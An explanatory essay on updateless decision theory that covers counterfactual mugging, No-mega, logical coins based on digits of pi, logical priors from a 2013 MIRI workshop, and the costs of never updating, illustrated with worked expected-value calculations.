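You have spent a long time trying to work out the colour, and your estimate has gone up and down. Other people have also collected evidence without your knowledge and run a prediction market, where traders bet on the colour and the price serves as a running estimate. Omega now tells you the marble is blue, shows you a chart of past prices and asks for the 1,000 units.

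If *r* is the probability of red, being a payer is worth

1,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*) = 1,000(2*r* − 1),

which is positive when *r* is above one half. The figures below are invented to show how much depends on the choice of *r*.

| Whose probability of red | *r* | Value of being a payer |
|---|---|---|
| Yours at the start | 0.6 | +200 |
| Yours just before Omega spoke | 0.4 | −200 |
| The market's | 0.7 | +400 |
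| Yours after Omega spoke | 0 | −1,000 |

One reader thought you should obviously use your current probability, since it already takes account of your past estimates and everyone else's. But you now believe that the marble is blue, so this is the updateful answer. Another participant pointed out that a probability normally takes in all the facts that led you to ask for it, whereas here you have to leave some out. For example, if you look into the urn after Omega has told you the colour, what you see doesn't count.

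The same participant compared the problem to hindsight bias in legal cases. A court deciding whether someone was negligent has to ask how likely the accident looked beforehand, even though everyone now knows it happened. The court can judge from what was known when the defendant acted, but you made no earlier decision about the marble, so there is no obvious date to judge from.

The answer depends partly on what Omega holds fixed when it predicts you, which MBlume doesn't specify. Omega might ask what you would have done if the marble had been blue and your evidence exactly the same. Your response to this evidence then affects only worlds in which you have it, so even an updateless chooser should use her latest estimate of 0.4 and refuse. Or Omega might imagine the whole blue world, including the evidence you would probably have found there. Your reward in red worlds then depends on how you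 respond to evidence that points to blue. If you refuse whenever you see such evidence, you lose most of the reward, so you should use your first estimate of 0.6 and pay.

Alice can run into the second kind of case. Suppose that she glimpses the deck before she draws. Half the time she has a good glimpse, which makes her 80% sure that she will get a low card, and otherwise she becomes 80% sure of a high one. Bob knows about these glimpses but not what she saw. If her policy is to show low cards only after a good glimpse, Bob states 5/6 when she is silent, and she loses about 42¢ on average, against 25¢ for never showing. But once she has had a good glimpse, the same policy costs her an average of only 14¢, because a high card has become unlikely. So she should commit to silence before the glimpse, but after a good one, and still before she draws, she would rather commit to showing a low card.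 "Before the draw" therefore doesn't specify precisely enough which state of knowledge she should judge from.

### The odds of meeting No-mega

The choice of standpoint also settles what to do about No-mega, the being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. No-mega asks you for nothing and offers you no choice. Before you open a box that holds one of the two, paying is the better policy only if the probability *p* of finding No-mega is below about 0.33. (One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* got 9/29, or about 0.31, by making the reward ten times the cost instead of a hundred.)

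Nesov replied that Omega is the one who has turned up, and another defender added that No-mega remains as unlikely as ever. A critic objected that an updateless chooser can't reason this way. She has to take No-mega into account if she uses the probabilities she had before anyone turned up, and if she uses what she knows now, she also knows that the coin landed tails.

The table shows the case where Omega and No-mega are equally likely to be in the box.

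| What you know | A payer expects | A refuser expects | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is still closed | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega has come out | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega's coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The recommendation changes twice as you learn more. To get the $4,950 figure, you have to judge the policy using the knowledge that Omega has come, but nothing you learn after that. The instruction to follow the policy that was best before you observed anything doesn't specify that point.

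One defence is that No-mega has an equally likely opposite. For every being that rewards refusers there could be another, "Metanomega", that rewards payers in the same way. Let *w* be the probability of meeting Omega, *n* the probability of No-mega and *m* the probability of Metanomega. Being a payer instead of a refuser then gains you

4,950*w* + 10,000(*m* − *n*)

on average. If *m* equals *n*, the two strange beings cancel out and you should pay, however unlikely Omega is. If they don't quite cancel, you should pay only if *n* exceeds *m* by less than 0.495*w*. Suppose the chance of ever meeting Omega is one in a million. No-mega then has to be more likely than its opposite by only about one in two million for refusing to be the better policy. Nobody has evidence that fine about beings nobody has met, so the defence relies on a feeling that the two ought to be equally likely.

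The critic eventually accepted that what you would do for Omega can matter in worlds without Omega, since No-mega may be predicting it there, but concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT pays are incomplete and misleading because the answer depends on *p*. That seems right. Nesov's description gives the odds of the coin but not the odds of other visitors, and most people assume there are no other visitors.

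### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, published in September 2009, Nesov replaced the coin toss with a digit of pi, which is harder to imagine turning out differently. Omega has found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Since 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would pay if it were even. A mathematical fact that serves as a coin for someone who hasn't worked it out is called a *logical coin*.

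Before you do the calculation, you have no reason to expect an even digit more than an odd one, so being a payer again seems worth $4,950. Afterwards, you know that the digit could never have been odd. Nesov wanted to get rid of the intuition that a coin could land either way while a mathematical truth could not. His original coin was deterministic, so given the state of the world beforehand, it couldn't have landed heads either, and the probability of one half reflects your ignorance in both cases.

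Omega doesn't control the coin toss, but it does choose which digit to look at. One reader noticed that Omega could look up the digits first and play only where it would collect. Nesov replied that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Without that stipulation, suppose a fraction *s* of these games are rigged so that you always have to pay. A policy of paying then earns an average of 4,950(1 − *s*) − 100*s* dollars per game, which is positive unless *s* is above 0.98, so you would have to suspect that nearly all the games are rigged to refuse for this reason.

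A cleverer response is to work out the digit and refuse only if it is even, in which case you keep your $100. If it is odd, Omega's simulation of you works that out and is willing to pay, so you collect $10,000. You seem to win either way, averaging $5,000, which is $50 more than a payer gets.

This plan works against an Omega that only runs you and watches. But Nesov's Omega wants to know what you would do *if the digit were even*, and your plan for that case is to refuse. He describes how Omega might find out. Your decision procedure contains a routine that calculates the digit and an instruction that acts on the result. Omega replaces the routine with the answer "even" and runs the rest. If the output is a refusal, you get nothing when the digit is really odd.

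### What would you do if a false sum were true?

One reader asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the 10,000th digit of pi. Zero is even, so Omega would ask him for $100, and it would have given him $10,000 if zero had been odd. But it is unclear how Omega would work out what he would do if zero were odd.

The reader came to think that even the question about pi has no objective answer, because Omega's conclusion depends on how its program makes the change. If you knew the program and the reward was large enough, you would rewrite yourself to produce whatever answer it rewards. A different Omega might reward a different rewriting, so no way of making decisions could be reflectively consistent for every Omega.

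Nesov thought that a coin flip, a distant digit of pi and the fact that 1 is odd differ only in how hard it is to change what you know about them. Your knowledge of the coin is confined to one place, so it is easy to change. Your knowledge of the digit is also easy to change, because it comes from a single calculation and affects little else you believe. Your belief that 1 is odd would be much harder to change, because so much else depends on it.

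An arithmetic example from the same discussion shows the difficulty. What is 13 × 3 if 3 × 3 is 8? If you multiply digit by digit in decimal, you get 38. If you multiply in binary, you never use the fact about 3 × 3, so you still get 39. The answer depends on how you multiply, so two people who agree about all of arithmetic could give different answers.

One suggested way around this is for Omega to run your program with a message saying that the digit is even, and see what you do. But if you calculate the digit yourself, you will find that the message is false and may conclude that you are in a simulation. Wei Dai suggested treating this uncertainty as a reason to pay. If your calculation comes out even, either the digit is even or Omega has altered your program to give that result. You can't tell which, so you should act as if you didn't know the digit, and pay. This argument doesn't require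 you to believe that pi could have been different but, like the earlier argument about simulations, it works only if Omega actually runs the altered copy.

Another suggestion, from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), is that when two conflicting statements about what the agent would do are both true, Omega should believe the one with the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" are both true, because a false statement implies everything. But the sensible one usually has a much shorter proof. To show that she would pay, Omega only has to read the relevant part of her program, whereas the proof of the absurd one begins by calculating the digit. A critic asked what happens if the parity of the digit is very easy to prove. The reply was that the digit would then make a poor coin, because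 even a causal agent would have worked out its parity in advance and so would never have committed to paying.

In the most convincing version, nobody today has the computing power to learn anything about the ten-billionth digit of pi, but later everybody will. Today Omega estimates the probability that you will pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd. When the digit becomes known, you can choose whether to pay $1 if it is odd, and you receive $10 with the probability Omega estimated if it is even. If Omega correctly expects you to pay, you gain an average of $4.50, judged from today. Omega never has to simulate someone who finds a false sum true, because it makes its estimate before anyone knows which sum is false. The obvious earlier state of knowledge to judge the policy from is the one everybody was in when Omega made its estimate.

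### Ignorance inherited from your makers

A logical coin is uncertain only to an agent that finds the mathematics hard, which causes trouble when one agent designs another. Suppose you are writing an AI's decision procedure and don't know the millionth digit of pi. You would like the AI to pay if Omega asks, even if the AI can instantly prove that the digit is even. To the AI, this may look like giving up money because of a trivial fact of arithmetic.

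*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes from this that a reflectively consistent AI seems to need a fixed *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises. The AI would still care about worlds with different mathematics after proving them impossible, in proportion to how likely its makers had thought them. The post's author calls it speculative and probably confused.

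Researchers tried to construct such a prior at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in September 2013. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, they wanted an agent that pays in a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi but still calculates the digit when offered a straight bet.

The researchers' first attempt built a mathematical theory one axiom at a time, checking only that it had no short proof of a contradiction. This failed because adding an axiom and adding its negation could both lead to a short proof of a contradiction, leaving no way to continue. The second attempt scored theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but it made the same assumption imply both a statement and its denial. The third, which they thought worked, picks valid proofs at random with a probability that depends on their length. Among the proofs that start by assuming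 the agent takes a particular action and end in a payoff, it counts how often each payoff appears. The agent can do this even in a theory with a false axiom, such as one that gets the billionth digit of pi wrong, and then average over several theories.

One remaining problem was that an agent that gives equal weight to "even" and "odd" will take a straight bet on the digit without calculating it. The solution, based on a proposal of Dai's, has the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer to give. At even odds, betting $1 on "even" gains nothing on average, but a program that calculates the digit and bets on the result wins $1 in both the "even" theory and the "odd" one, so the agent runs it. With Omega, a program that calculates the digit and refuses to pay if it is even gets nothing in either theory, while a program that pays regardless averages $4,950.

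This agent doesn't have to avoid learning the digit. It uses the digit in every case where its makers, who didn't know the digit, would have wanted it to. But it has to rely on its makers to tell it which cases those are.

### What it costs not to update

One researcher who has tried to build agents of this kind argues that they face an unavoidable trade-off. Knowing more mathematics helps you in all sorts of situations, many of them unpredictable. But if you let a new fact change your answer to Omega, you give up the reward you would have had in the other branch. The trade-off applies to every fact you might learn, from the trillionth digit of pi to Fermat's last theorem. There are countless partly updateless agents, which update on some facts and not on others, between those that never revise their policy and those that always choose afresh.

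If you can foresee how a fact will be useful, you can plan around the problem. Suppose the trillionth digit is useful only because a quiz show host may ask you for it. You can resolve to calculate it for the host and ignore it when dealing with Omega, as the agent from the workshop would.

The hard cases are the ones you can't foresee. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on what you have learned, you have already updated, and if it doesn't, your ignorant earlier self is still making the choice. Updateless agents can use information whenever doing so is best according to their prior, but they can't correct the prior when it leads to a foolish choice.

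The game of chicken shows how foolish it can be. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. Say that winning is worth 10, swerving 0 and crashing −100. A driver who is 95% sure that the other will swerve expects

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

from committing immediately to drive straight on. If both reason like this, they crash. A little more thought might have told each of them that the other was making the same calculation. But each also has a reason not to think, because a driver who finds out that the other has already committed will have to swerve. The researcher was replying to people who hope that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflicts like this simply by being updateless. Two AIs that both hurry to commit from a poor prior could end up worse off than two that wait and see.

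A natural compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. You would pay Omega if the game used a coin toss and refuse if it used a digit of pi. You would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and you would do badly only in games that depend on logical coins, which may be rare. One objection is that similar situations could be common in bargaining, where working out what the other side will do can weaken your position. Another is that calculation and observation are hard to separate. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined a safe that you can open once you solve a mathematical problem. Before you solve it, not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the solution. Even so, the compromise seems easier to live with than never updating on your own calculations.

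A later exchange considered whether the chance that you miscalculated the digit of pi is enough reason to pay. You can't check the whole calculation at once, so the digit may really be odd, in which case your willingness to pay will earn you $10,000. If the chance of this is *e*, paying is worthwhile when 10,000*e* is more than 100(1 − *e*), so *e* has to be more than about 1%. Someone who did the calculation by hand might have that much doubt, but someone who checked it on three computers wouldn't, and nobody is that unsure about 2 + 2.

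### How far back should you go?

Even without logical coins, if you want to follow the policy you would have committed to, you have to decide how much of your present knowledge to set aside. One writer sympathetic to these theories admits not knowing how to decide. You could go back to the moment before Omega spoke, to your childhood, or to before you were born. As a child you may have belonged to a religion you have since rejected, and you probably don't want to carry out the policy you would have chosen then.

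You could instead imagine a wiser version of your earlier self, who knows everything you know now except how the coin landed. But then you have to decide exactly what she knows. She can ignore No-mega if she knows that Omega is the one who turns up, but she refuses to pay if she knows how the coin landed. You end up giving her just enough knowledge to recommend paying, and someone who refuses to pay can fairly ask why anyone should take her advice.

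Going further back also changes which policies are available. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert would like to be someone who pays the driver. Judged from before the trip, a better policy might be to refuse all lifts, so that her younger self would foresee this and never go into the desert so badly prepared. Turning down a ride for that reason seems absurd when she is dying of thirst. But if she rejects the policy because she is already in the desert, she lets an observation decide which commitments count. Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because the coin has already landed does the same.

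Some earlier standpoints are still better than others. If people agree on a plan, as Psy-Kosh's deciders could have, they can judge it from what they knew when they agreed. Alice knows the rules and the deck before she draws, and if Bob watches her commit, that is the obvious moment to judge from. Nesov's story has no agreement or commitment, so an updateless chooser has to choose the standpoint herself.

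### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on how far back to go. UDT has you do what your earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation you might face. In textbook probability theory, your earlier self can do this because their prior already contains every possible world, and experience only rules some of them out.

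A real agent is part of the world and much smaller than it, so she can't hold a complete description of it, let alone of every world there might have been. She has to think of new possibilities as she goes along, and her earlier self didn't know enough to decide what to do about them.

Most people who meet Nesov's problem for the first time have never considered that a stranger might reward them for what they would have done after a different coin toss. If your earlier self gave that possibility zero probability, the formula for UDT multiplies Omega's payments by zero, so paying and refusing come out equal. If your earlier self had thought of Omega but no other such being, any probability above zero, however small, favours paying. If your earlier self had also thought of No-mega, the choice depends on how likely each of them is compared with the other.

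One proposed repair, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise her prior when she thinks of a new possibility. She asks what probability she would have given it if she had been aware of it all along, then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. Someone who had never considered Omega before meeting it can therefore still include it in her prior. But she has to choose the new probabilities after the coin has landed, when she already knows which ones would lead to her paying $100, and she has no record of what she would have chosen earlier.
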